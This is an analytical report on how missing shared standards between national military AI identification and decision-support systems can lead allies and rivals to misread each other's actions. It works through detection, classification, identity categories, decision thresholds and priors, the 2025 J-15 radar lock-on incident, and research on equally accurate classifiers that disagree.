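# Missing shared standards between national military AI systems as a cause of miscommunication

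## From sensor signal to military response

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in sensor data, sort them into categories such as friendly and hostile, and advise commanders on how to respond. States mostly build or buy these systems separately, each with its own data, threat categories and rules on when to act. Two systems can therefore receive the same signal and lead to different actions, which an ally or a rival may misunderstand. Common technical standards or common rules of engagement might reduce that danger. Rules of engagement are orders that define when, against what and with whose permission a force may use weapons. How much either would help depends on where the difference between the systems arises.

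*Lessons in Learning* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, illustrates the problem on a small scale. CNAS fellow Josh Wallin describes a fictional case set in 2035, during a war in eastern Europe. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres detects what looks like a tank among trees. A commander sends the only two loitering munitions available, drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. They come from different manufacturers. As they approach, one classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents any human from resolving the disagreement, the munitions' batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

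Wallin considers several options. The munitions could defer to the surveillance drone, which probably has better sensors. They could call off the strike if there is any doubt. Or each could follow its own logic, in which case one might attack while the other holds back. All of these are defensible, and someone has to choose between them before launch. Human crews can rely on training and conversation, as CNAS (2025) noted when it announced the report, but autonomous systems from different vendors must be programmed in advance to coordinate.

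The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such conflicts happen. Both munitions also belong to one force under one commander. Wallin notes that they might fail to agree even while exchanging their classifications perfectly well, which would be a disagreement rather than a miscommunication. Miscommunication occurs when someone takes a message or action to mean something other than what its sender intended. Following a signal from the sensor to the response helps show where disagreement might turn into miscommunication.

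### Detection and tracking

A radar receives far more echoes than its operators can use, so its software discards many of them. General Glen VanHerck, who led the joint American and Canadian air defence command NORAD, said in February 2023 that "velocity gates" remove slow-moving clutter, DefenseScoop reported. NORAD had just adjusted those gates after finding a Chinese surveillance balloon. Its deputy commander told Canada's Parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the command had tuned its sensors for long-range aircraft and cruise missiles. Loosening the filter let through slower objects with weaker echoes, which probably explains why NORAD found more objects in the weeks that followed. It also raised the risk of false contacts from birds or windblown dust.

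So the same radar echo can register as an object in one country's system but not in another's, before any AI has classified anything. An outside observer might also have mistaken NORAD's two weeks of increased activity for a rise in intrusions, when much of the change came from a radar setting. States have a reason to keep such settings secret, because an opponent who knows the threshold can try to fly below it.

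Software then joins successive detections into a track, the record that a system keeps of one object as it moves. This sounds mechanical, but it too involves choices. The main public account of American practice is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), written for the senior officers of the US armed services. It allows a single track to stand for a whole formation, and it allows operators to extend the identity of one aircraft to others flying with it, a method it nicknames "guilt by association". The method raises the risk of firing on friends and of sparing enemies. (A new edition appeared in April 2023. Its definition of combat identification differs by one word, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.)

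### Classification

A classifier is a program that assigns a detected object to a category, usually with a score for how likely that category is. Its output depends heavily on the reference data its builders gave it. Several allies, for example, fly the F-35 fighter. *RAF, RAAF reactivate squadron for F-35 reprogramming mission* (King, 2024) describes the fighter's "mission data" as the information that lets aircraft and crew sense, identify, locate and counter threats in the electromagnetic spectrum. Britain, Australia and Canada program their own files at a joint unit in Florida, which Janes describes as a way to reprogram the aircraft quickly for "sovereign missions". Each F-35 country uses its own national version of the threat library, according to *NATO Accelerates Multi-National F-35 Common Threat Library* (Osborn, 2024), so identical aircraft may carry different reference data. Countries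 have reason to keep these libraries secret, because a library reveals what a country's intelligence services have collected, and a rival who read it would know which emissions to change.

Other evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded question to an aircraft and treats a correct coded reply as proof that it is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, a civilian airliner without the military code, or a friend with a broken transponder, so each force must decide how suspiciously to treat it.

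Developers of a classifier that learns from examples also choose the training images and their labels, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep both private. The prior is the probability of a threat that a system assumes before it processes the current signal. Two governments can reasonably set different priors for the same stretch of sea if only one of them expects an attack there.

The method of combining sensor reports also matters. A sensor can report a single label or a degree of belief in each category. *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars Using Dezert-Smarandache Theory* (2023) takes the second approach and compares several rules for merging these beliefs. Dempster's rule multiplies the two sensors' beliefs in each category and rescales the products to add up to one. PCR1 keeps the original products and divides the remaining belief, on which the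 sensors conflict, among the categories in proportion to the total belief each received from both sensors.

In an invented example, one sensor assigns 0.9 to hostile and 0.1 to friend, while another assigns 0.3 to hostile and 0.7 to friend. Multiplying the matching values gives 0.27 for hostile and 0.07 for friend, which leaves 0.66 in conflict. Dempster's rule gives a belief in hostile of 0.27 ÷ 0.34, about 0.79. PCR1 gives 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.66, about 0.67. If a force's decision threshold (the probability of a threat above which it acts) is 0.75, the same evidence leads it to act under Dempster's rule and wait under PCR1. If CNAS's two munitions each assign 95% to their own answer, both rules return an even split, which doesn't resolve the disagreement.

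### Identity categories

Forces need a short common vocabulary for the result. NATO's is STANAG 1241, a standardization agreement intended to establish the identities that members use when exchanging tactical information (NATO, 2005). The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) reproduces the agreement's definitions of six identity categories, and *Fusion of Identification Information* gives the wording of a newer draft. The two versions differ slightly.

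| Identity category | Department of Defense, 2014 | Newer draft of STANAG 1241 |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | Allied military object, or one that both supports friendly forces and belongs to an allied nation or friendly faction |
| Assumed friend | Taken for a friend because of characteristics, behaviour or origin | Taken for a friend or a neutral on the same grounds |
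| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | The same, and belongs to neither side's military |
| Unknown | Evaluated but not identified | Evaluated, and meets the criteria for no other category |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile | Potentially belongs to opposing forces, or potentially threatens friendly forces or their mission |
| Hostile | Threatens friendly forces | Belongs to opposing forces, or threatens friendly forces or their mission |

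Under the draft, an unarmed enemy transport flying home is hostile because it belongs to the enemy, whereas under the older wording somebody must first decide that it poses a threat. An ally's airliner fits the older definition of a friend but looks more like a neutral under the draft. *Fusion of Identification Information* warns that the definitions allow more than one interpretation, then adopts one for its own calculations.

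A larger gap is in the criteria for each category. Two allies can both report "hostile" in conformity with the standard but on quite different grounds. In American practice, the joint force commander approves the meaning of each category and the criteria for it for the operation at hand. Staff turn the criteria into an identification matrix, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a "logic tree" for sorting tracks. They may also use procedural identification, which counts an aircraft as friendly if it keeps to the prescribed routes and heights. An aircraft that strays may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it.

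### From label to action

Forces share tracks and identity categories over tactical data links, which are radio networks such as Link 16. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, operators detect a track, identify and label it, and send it out as fast as possible by data link, voice or text. The command system then assesses the threat and picks a weapon if one is needed. If the receiving unit gets only the label, it cannot tell whether "suspect" is based on a radar signature or a missed turn.

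Newer AI has spread fastest in threat assessment, in the form of decision support systems, which gather data and recommend actions to a commander without taking them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of these systems: taking in data, generating insights, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that carry out a decision, sharing the knowledge base, and connecting to existing systems. Such a system might show an air defender a list of possible threats alongside the units able to intercept them. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for one of these systems, the Maven Smart System. Ukraine has Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own.

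A system that automates steps arguably does more than advise. Once a human approves a target, Maven can automatically send target information and fire orders to artillery units. Sharing information through such systems can also be awkward for allies, because the systems can filter or redact what each user receives according to classification and release rules. Coalition partners may therefore work from different information by design.

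Under NATO's definition, designating an object as hostile "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage". American doctrine separates three authorities. Identification authority lets a unit assign the category. Commit authority lets it prepare, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or ordering a missile battery to track the object. Engagement authority lets it shoot. A commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority at a higher level to prevent a junior command from accidentally escalating.

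Orders called weapons control status further limit when a crew may fire. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. An unknown track is therefore a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". Members of a coalition may also place limits, called national caveats, on their own forces. States guard these rules too, because an opponent who knows exactly what triggers a response can act just short of it. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), an American manual for all four services that covers combat identification, has appendices on a classified network.

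A rival can usually observe only the response, which may be a shot, a warning, an interception, a radar lock, or nothing. A battery that has authority to commit but not to engage will track an aircraft with its missiles ready, and the pilot cannot tell that it lacks permission to engage.

### Written rules and learned models

Much of the historical evidence on automated air defence concerns systems that did not learn from data. Patriot, a land-based missile system, and Aegis, which defends warships, entered service in the 1980s with what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. When operators switched the function on, these systems could engage aircraft and missiles automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say automatic identification saves time and labour in crowded skies, but warn that it can also lead forces to fire on their own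 side, attack civilians, or protect an enemy. The U.S. Air Force likewise urges great caution with autonomous combat identification.

An investigator can read a written rule and see which condition an aircraft met. A learned model instead uses numerical weights fitted to training examples, and it may fail on objects unlike those examples in ways its developers did not foresee. Old accidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a modern classifier will err, but they are much more useful for predicting what happens when a crew then has seconds to accept or reject the machine's label, because that step has changed less.

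Each state chooses how much control humans keep, and slogans tend to obscure the differences. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. With Patriot or Aegis in automatic mode, the human decision may be the earlier one to switch that mode on. Two states could both promise "human control" when one means deciding what to shoot and the other means switching on the automatic mode.

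### Allies, unconnected friends and rivals

Allies on a shared network exchange explicit messages, and they miscommunicate when a message arrives intact but the receiver understands it differently from the sender. For example, one force sends "hostile" to mean that a track met its criteria, and a partner with stricter criteria takes it as near-certain proof. Interoperability is the ability of forces' systems to exchange information, understand it in the same way and act together. It covers this case only if shared understanding gets as much attention as the exchange of information.

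Friendly forces often operate side by side without such a network, even within one country. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study of friendly fire, recounts that US Navy and Air Force radios were not always compatible during the 1991 Gulf War, and that planners struggled to transmit the long daily orders for air missions. Without these messages, forces have to infer each other's intentions from behaviour. When a returning pilot turns towards a base to land, a battery crew that never received the flight plan may mistake the turn for an attack run. After an accident, this is easy to confuse with a plain sensor error, in which a classifier mistakes one airframe for another. A sensor error is not miscommunication, because nobody has misread an intention.

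Rivals share neither labels nor data, and each has reason to deceive the other. They communicate through visible military actions and occasional statements that the other side may not believe. Miscommunication between them typically means reading too much or too little intent into an action. A government may mistake an automated radar lock for a deliberate threat, or dismiss a deliberate warning as a malfunction. A shared vocabulary of identity categories would do little to prevent these errors, because a rival would need to know which responses were deliberately ordered and which came from a default setting. Militaries are very reluctant to reveal that information.

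The claim that missing shared standards cause miscommunication has three links, each of which could fail while the others hold.

1. National systems differ, so that the same signal produces different labels, scores or recommendations.
2. The difference changes what forces do. It will not if a human overrules the software, or if both scores fall on the same side of the threshold.
3. An ally or a rival misreads the changed response, taking it to mean something that the force behind it did not intend.

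## Theory: why the same signal can produce different responses

Two forces can run the same data about an aircraft through the same software and still act differently, because the decision also depends on how likely each force thought an attack was beforehand and how much it fears each of the two mistakes it could make. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, describes both factors exactly. It can show which settings two states would have to share to act alike, and what happens when a rival guesses those settings wrongly, but not how often real systems diverge.

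### The threshold for engaging

Suppose a force detects an unidentified aircraft, and let p be the probability that it is attacking. The force can fire or hold fire. Firing on an innocent aircraft incurs a loss C_false, and holding fire against a real attacker incurs a loss C_missed. For simplicity, correct decisions incur no loss.

Engaging is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_missed. Engaging is the cheaper choice when

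(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. If a missed attack is four times as bad as a mistaken engagement, it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If a force considers shooting down an innocent aircraft nine times as bad as missing an attacker, it should wait until it is 90% sure the aircraft is attacking. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so someone has to choose that ratio but doesn't have to assign an absolute value to a life.

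Real crews have more than two options. They can wait, radio a warning or send a fighter to look. Each extra option adds another threshold, but the reasoning stays the same.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

To find p, a force combines its prior with the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the chance of seeing the signal from an attacker divided by the chance of seeing it from an innocent aircraft. If 60% of attackers and 3% of innocent aircraft fly a certain profile, that profile has a likelihood ratio of 20.

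An aircraft that flies an attack profile may still be more likely innocent than not. If 20 of 1,000 aircraft are attackers, 12 of them will fly the profile, and so will about 29 of the 980 innocent aircraft. Only about 29% of the aircraft that fly the profile are therefore attackers.

Bayes' rule does the same sum in one line if probabilities are written as odds, p / (1 − p):

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

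NATO's process for combining identity evidence works on the same principle. The rule separates the likelihood ratio, which a sensor can establish, from the prior.

A classifier that learns from examples also contains a prior, even if nobody chose it. If half of the training examples were attackers, the classifier will tend to score this profile at about 0.95. That is correct where half of all aircraft are attacking, but where only one in fifty is, the correct score is 0.29. Engineers can easily correct the score if they know the proportion of attackers in the training set, but an ally who receives only the score usually won't know it. Developers also affect the score when they penalise a missed attacker more heavily than a false alarm during training.

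*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the scholar James Johnson's warning that training on human data will build the biases of states and designers into weapons. Some of those biases will be errors, but others will be assumptions about how likely events are and how bad each outcome would be, which somebody had good reason to choose but never wrote down.

### A published example

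The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, published a fuller version of this calculation in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999). The paper combines four sources of evidence about an aircraft: IFF equipment, a visual observer, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, and reports over a data link. IFF has two outputs (a reply or none) and each of the others has three (friend, hostile or undetermined), which makes 54 combinations.

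Ralston invented the performance figures and assumed that the four sources err independently, so their likelihood ratios multiply. The strongest evidence of hostility is no IFF reply (a ratio of 2.25) together with a "hostile" report from the observer (5), the recognition sensor (6) and the data link (4), which gives a combined ratio of 270.

The system then picks one of five labels, running from "hostile" through three grades of "unknown" to "friend". Generally only "hostile" leads to an engagement. Ralston assigned a cost to each wrong label and worked out which thresholds would minimise the total. For the "hostile" label, the likelihood ratio has to exceed

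(probability of friend / probability of enemy) × (extra cost of calling a friend "hostile" / extra cost of not calling an enemy "hostile")

where "extra" means compared with the next label down, "unknown-assume enemy". With only two labels this is the engagement rule again, in terms of odds.

Ralston compared three cases in which the sensors performed identically. In the first, 90% of the aircraft in the area were friendly. With the costs in the example, the threshold for "hostile" was 81, so the combination worth 270 qualified. In the second, the share of friends rose to 99%, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. The same costs then put the threshold at 891, which no combination of sensor readings reached, so the lowest-cost policy was never to call anything hostile. In the third, half the aircraft were enemies, and mistaking an enemy for a friend cost as much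 as the opposite mistake. Many more combinations then qualified as "hostile".

Caution also makes the system miss enemies. When 90% of contacts are friends, it labels fewer than one friend in a thousand as hostile, but it identifies only 13% of real enemies as hostile.

The most useful result for allies is that sensor performance alone determines how the 54 combinations rank from most to least suspicious, while the priors and the harm assigned to each kind of error alone determine the cutoff for engaging. Of the roughly 10^16 ways to sort the combinations into "engage" and "don't engage", Ralston shows that only 55 follow the ranking, and each is the best available for some balance between hitting friends and missing enemies. Two allies could buy the same sensors, agree on every technical standard, rank every track in the same order and still sensibly choose different rules from those 55.

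Divergent priorities, meaning different costs and priors, are therefore a separate problem from a bad sensor or a badly trained classifier, and better engineering won't remove them. Ralston expected commanders to set the costs largely by subjective judgment, taking account of what enemy aircraft might be carrying, how vulnerable their targets were and the political consequences of friendly fire. All of these vary between theatres.

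### Two states and one signal

An invented example shows what sharing some of these settings would achieve. Two allies, State A and State B, receive a signal that an attacker is 20 times as likely to produce as an innocent aircraft. State A rarely sees attacks and considers a missed attack and a false alarm equally bad. State B expects attacks more often and considers a missed attack four times as bad as a false alarm.

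| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Decision threshold | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Odds before the signal | 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |
| Odds after the signal | 0.41 | 5 |
| Probability of attack | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Response | Hold | Engage |

If the allies adopt a common threshold of 0.5 but keep their own priors, A still reaches a probability of 0.29 and holds, while B still reaches 0.83 and engages. If they instead adopt a common prior of 0.02 but keep their own thresholds, both reach 0.29, which is too low for A to engage but high enough for B. If they share both the threshold and the prior, both hold.

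It also helps to ask how strong a signal each state needs before it engages.

| What they share | Likelihood ratio A needs | Likelihood ratio B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 49 | 4 |
| Prior of 0.02 | 49 | About 12 |
| Both | 49 | 49 |

If a signal falls between the two numbers in a row, one ally fires and the other does not. B's prior already equals its threshold, so the slightest evidence of an attack makes it fire. Sharing either the prior or the threshold narrows the range of signals on which the allies disagree, and sharing both eliminates it. The outcome also depends on which value they share. If they had shared B's threshold of 0.2, both would have fired on this signal, but a weaker one with a ratio of 10 would still have split them.

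Common rules of engagement are roughly an agreement on thresholds, and pooled intelligence might align the two states' priors. A data link that carries only tracks and labels does neither, so two forces on the same network can still reach different decisions about the same aircraft. Sharing both thresholds and priors ensures the same response only if the two states' classifiers extract the same likelihood ratio from the signal, and only tests on real models can measure how often they do.

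### How one state misreads the other

So far A and B only act differently. A misreading also requires one of them to draw a conclusion about the other's intentions. Suppose they are rivals, and B's air defence radar locks on to one of A's aircraft, focusing on it as it would to guide a missile. A has to decide whether B is attacking.

B might lock on because it is attacking, or because its software has classed A's aircraft as a possible threat and B is preparing to defend itself. A's own forces lock on defensively in only about 2% of encounters in which they have no plan to attack, and A assumes the same rate for B. But B has a lower threshold, and its true rate is 15%.

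Let the prior probability that B is attacking be 0.05, and let B lock on 90% of the time when it does attack. A calculates:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045 / 0.064 = 70%

With the true rate the answer is:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.045 / 0.1875 = 24%

A is right about the radar, the aircraft and the arithmetic, but it wrongly judges B by A's own threshold. Since A engages above 0.5, that error is enough to make it fire when it should have held. These numbers are also invented, and the result depends on A being fairly cautious. A state with a threshold of 0.2 would fire even at 24%, so knowing more about B would not restrain it.

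A can also make the opposite error. If it believed that B's equipment locked on by accident in 30% of harmless encounters, it would estimate the chance of an attack at 14% and might ignore a deliberate warning.

Experience should help, but it may not. Over 100 encounters, A expects about six lock-ons and sees about 19. It could conclude that B's radar locks on more readily than it thought, or it could keep its 2% assumption and conclude that B is more aggressive. To explain the extra lock-ons by aggression, A would have to believe that B was preparing to attack in 19% of encounters instead of 5%, and it would then read the next lock-on as 91% likely to be an attack. B would attack in only about five of the 100 encounters, which should correct this belief unless A thinks its own firmness deterred the other attacks.

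Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) modelled a similar problem in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, in which people learn about the world partly by watching what others do. What people do depends on their tastes and attitudes to risk as well as on their beliefs. If everyone correctly understands how these tastes and attitudes vary across the population, they eventually learn the truth. But a slight misperception of that variation can badly distort what they learn in the long run.

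That model has a large population of observers and no crisis, so it is only an analogy for two rival air forces. The fragility also isn't universal. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) lists later work in which learning survives small errors, and one case in which people make fewer mistakes if they slightly underrate the quality of other people's information.

### A disputed lock-on near Okinawa

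On 6 December 2025, Chinese J-15 fighters from the aircraft carrier Liaoning directed their radar at Japanese F-15s south-east of Okinawa. They did so intermittently for about three minutes in the afternoon, and for about 30 minutes in the evening against a different aircraft. The two governments disagreed about how often a lock-on is innocent, which is the number A got wrong. Human pilots flew all of these aircraft, so the incident is not evidence about AI.

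*What the J-15 Radar Illumination Incident Reveals About the Chinese Military's Culture* (Aita, 2025) cites press analysis that the signals were consistent with fire-control radar, which a pilot uses just before launching a missile. China's foreign ministry called it search radar. According to Jiji Press' *China Claims Radar Lock-On Conducted for Search Purposes*, the ministry's spokesman said that carrier aircraft of all countries commonly use such radar in training and that it helps keep flights safe. If that is right, aircraft often emit this signal without hostile intent. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) replied that half an hour of intermittent illumination went beyond what safe flying requires. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Rejects China's Claim on Radar Use*, Japan's chief cabinet secretary added that pilots searching an area for safety don't switch the radar on and off.

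Knowing the type of radar might have settled the argument, but Japan's defence minister did not name it. Analysts think the minister did not want to reveal which Chinese frequencies Japan can detect, according to Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* (2025).

Aita, a former Japanese fighter pilot at the defence ministry's research institute, doubts that such behaviour is mainly a political message from Beijing. Aita argues that Chinese naval aviation rewards bravado, rarely if ever punishes dangerous flying, and has up to three layers of command, which makes clear rules of engagement hard to write. Aita intends this as criticism and bases it on a handful of incidents seen from one side. But a Japanese pilot who believed it would have less reason to treat the next lock-on as a sign of attack, because it implies that Chinese pilots often lock on without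 meaning to attack.

### Signals between rivals when machines act

Governments often use military moves as messages. They send troops to a border partly so that the other side will see them and reconsider. Since anyone can bluff, the other side has to work out which threats are real. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) gives the standard answer, that a threat is credible if a bluffer would lose too much by making it.

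A state can back a signal by spending resources immediately, for example by mobilising an army, which theorists call a sunk cost. Or it can expose itself to a penalty if it later backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters will remember, which they call tying one's hands. A small "tripwire" garrison near a border does both. It costs money and puts soldiers at risk from the start, and its destruction would make it very hard for the government to stay out of a war.

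In the lock-on model, making a signal harder to send makes it more informative, because states with no plan to fight send it less often. If a minister has to approve every lock-on, lock-ons are rare in peacetime and each one is strong evidence of a plan to fight. They are more common, and much weaker evidence, if software triggers one whenever a score passes 0.2. A lock-on has a likelihood ratio of 45 if states with no plan to fight send it 2% of the time, but only 6 if they send it 15% of the time. An observer who can't tell whether a minister approved the lock-on or software triggered it doesn't know which ratio to use.

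CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) argues that automation makes intentions harder to read, because even when an autonomous system works as designed, an adversary may not know whether any human wanted what the system did.

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* traces the problem to the theory of how states signal to and perceive each other. Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who shaped that theory, wrote about humans interpreting the choices of other humans. People also tend to see intention where there is none, so an automated act will often look deliberate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models misjudged each other's nuclear signals in simulated crises, so having machines interpret the signals may not solve the problem.

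The difficulty may continue after the event. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports policy researcher Meserole's argument that a rival who mistakes an AI accident for aggression will be exceedingly hard to calm down. States normally clear up misunderstandings by presenting evidence until they agree on an explanation, but a state has little to present if it can't explain why its system fired or promise that it won't happen again.

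The claim in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply seems too strong. The lock-on model can account for an automated radar with a change to one number, and theorists accounted for misperception before AI became the issue. In Kurizaki's (2016) model of crisis bargaining, presented in *Signaling and perception in international crises*, the sender may bluff and the receiver may misperceive the signal. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that AI will change the character of statecraft but not its nature, and Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of a great deal of hype.

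Sterbenz and Trager also dispute that autonomous weapons always make it harder to show resolve. If a strong state can fight a much weaker one using only cheap machines, the weaker state knows its opponent would lose little by carrying out a threat, so the threat is credible even if the strong state doesn't risk soldiers. Between states that can badly hurt each other, war would still do great damage even if both sides used cheap machines. Sending drones then proves little about resolve, and a government that wants to convince its rival must use older signals, such as tripwire forces. Their argument concerns deliberate threats, though, and doesn't help an observer who is unsure whether anybody meant to send one.

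In principle, a state could use automation to tie its own hands by announcing that its defences will fire automatically on anything that crosses a line. The threat would be credible if a rival could check that nobody was able to switch the defences off, but a rival can't inspect a software setting from outside. Leaders also tend to dislike giving up control over escalation, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports that players in a wargame at RAND, an American research institute, did use their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. The speed of the machines also led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and the report concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

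Some evidence suggests that people respond differently when they know a machine was involved. *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studied how AI affects military decisions. In a Cato Institute talk, *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, Lin-Greenberg described survey experiments in which the use of AI by either side significantly changed the choices of American national security practitioners. Just Security cites research in which experts were less forgiving of a deadly error by a rival's AI than of the same error by a human, apparently because they wanted to punish the rival for delegating the decision.

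These are answers to hypothetical questions, and a government in a real crisis may behave differently. If the finding holds, explaining that a machine had locked on by itself would lower the other side's estimate of hostile intent but also give it a new reason to retaliate, so openness might not calm the crisis.

### Legitimate differences

B may have good reasons to use a different threshold from A's, so states should not necessarily all adopt the same one. B's cities might be four minutes' flight from a hostile airfield, while A's are an ocean away. Suppose a mistaken engagement would cause B a loss of one unit and a missed attack a loss of four. At a 0.83 probability of attack, B's expected loss is 3.3 units if it holds and 0.17 if it engages. Requiring B to hold, as A does, would make its expected loss about 20 times as large.

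Differences in priors are harder to justify as national preferences, because a certain share of the aircraft crossing a given stretch of sea really are attackers. If A's prior is 2% and B's is 20% for the same aircraft, at least one is wrong, unless they mean different things by "attacker". An aircraft that threatens B may be no danger to A, so both figures can be right if each side counts only threats to itself.

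Rivals may not need to match their settings. In the lock-on model, B can keep its threshold if A knows that B locks on in 15% of harmless encounters. B could tell A this figure, but it has a reason to hide it and also a reason to inflate it, since a state planning an attack would want its rival to ignore lock-ons. B's word alone is therefore weak evidence. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends pledges that bring political, reputational or financial harm to a state that breaks them. A could also count B's lock-ons itself, although B might lock on harmlessly for months to make A less alert.

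CNAS and Just Security both concede that humans also differ in their thresholds and do things their governments never intended. Software may have an advantage because engineers can test its threshold repeatedly before deployment, which they cannot do with an officer under stress. But CNAS observes that an officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and adjust to circumstances that no programmer foresaw. A badly chosen threshold also affects every unit that runs the software, whereas one officer's bad judgment affects one ship or battery at a time.

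### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between systems can be valuable. Suppose two systems each flag 90% of attackers and 5% of innocent aircraft, and their errors are independent. If the prior probability of an attack is 2%, a flag from one system raises it to 27%. The probability then rises to 87% if the other system agrees, or drops to 4% if it disagrees. An operator who saw only the first system would not know about a disagreement, and so would have less reason to pause.

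Ralston's example shows the same benefit on a larger scale. With the original four sources, a rule that correctly labelled half of enemies as hostile also mislabelled about 1% of friends. Adding three more sources, none especially good, cut that to about 0.2%. The improvement depends on the new sources not repeating the old ones' mistakes.

The best-known case of useful disagreement is from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz notes that the system did not use machine learning, and worries that a future Petrov might trust a more impressive machine and stop acting as an independent check. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also sees the opposite possibility, that an AI adviser could challenge its users' assumptions and break up the groupthink that often develops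 under time pressure.

This is a reason for allies not to standardise everything. Classifiers trained on the same images will tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less likely to disagree and reveal an error. Ralston's separation of sensor performance from thresholds suggests a compromise in which allies agree on priors and on how heavily to weigh each kind of error, but keep their sensors and classifiers independent.

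However, disagreement is informative only when it comes from the evidence. In the example of A and B, both states judged that an attacker was 20 times more likely than a non-attacker to produce the signal. A held and B fired because they had different costs and priors, so their disagreement gave no information about the aircraft. A commander who saw "hold" from one ally and "engage" from the other could not have known why they differed. Allies who want to use disagreement as an alarm would have to exchange likelihood ratios as well as labels.

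## Tests that give the same data to different classifiers

In the example of States A and B, both states' software extracted the same likelihood ratio from the signal. Laboratory tests suggest that real programs often extract different ones, even when they have the same design, training data and accuracy score. Most of these tests use photographs, medical images or criminal records. A smaller number of military studies apply different combining rules to identical simulated sensor reports.

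### Equally accurate models

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) say that a prediction problem has predictive multiplicity when several models perform almost equally well but conflict on individual cases. Their smallest example has 100 data points with two yes-or-no features, and a point is positive if it has exactly one of them. The classifiers are linear, meaning they add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. No linear classifier can express an "exactly one" rule, so the best possible score is 75 out of 100. Four classifiers reach that score, and each misclassifies a different group of 25 points. Any two of them therefore disagree on 50 points, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

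The paper measures the problem in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer replaced the chosen model with a single competitor that is nearly as accurate. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one such competitor disagrees with the chosen model. In the small example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. On real data about whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model the developer picked.

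Two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If one errs on 5% of cases and the other on 6%, they disagree on at most 11%. This limit is low for two good military classifiers, but it applies only to the kind of data their developers used to measure the errors.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models can also agree on every yes-or-no answer and still assign conflicting probabilities. If one model gives an aircraft a 0.55 probability of being an attacker and another gives it 0.9, both classify it as an attacker at a cutoff of 0.5. A force with a decision threshold of 0.75 would engage on the second score but hold fire on the first. A test that compared only the yes-or-no answers would find no difference between the models.

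### New conditions

Classifiers disagree more when the data change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data. Patriot's written criteria for recognising a missile are the same in every copy, but training a neural network involves chance. A number called the random seed sets, among other things, the network's starting weights, and networks trained with different seeds can rely on different cues. If every tank in the training photographs has both tracks and a turret, one model may learn to look for tracks and another for turrets. Both will recognise those tanks equally well, but they may disagree about a bulldozer, which has tracks but no turret.

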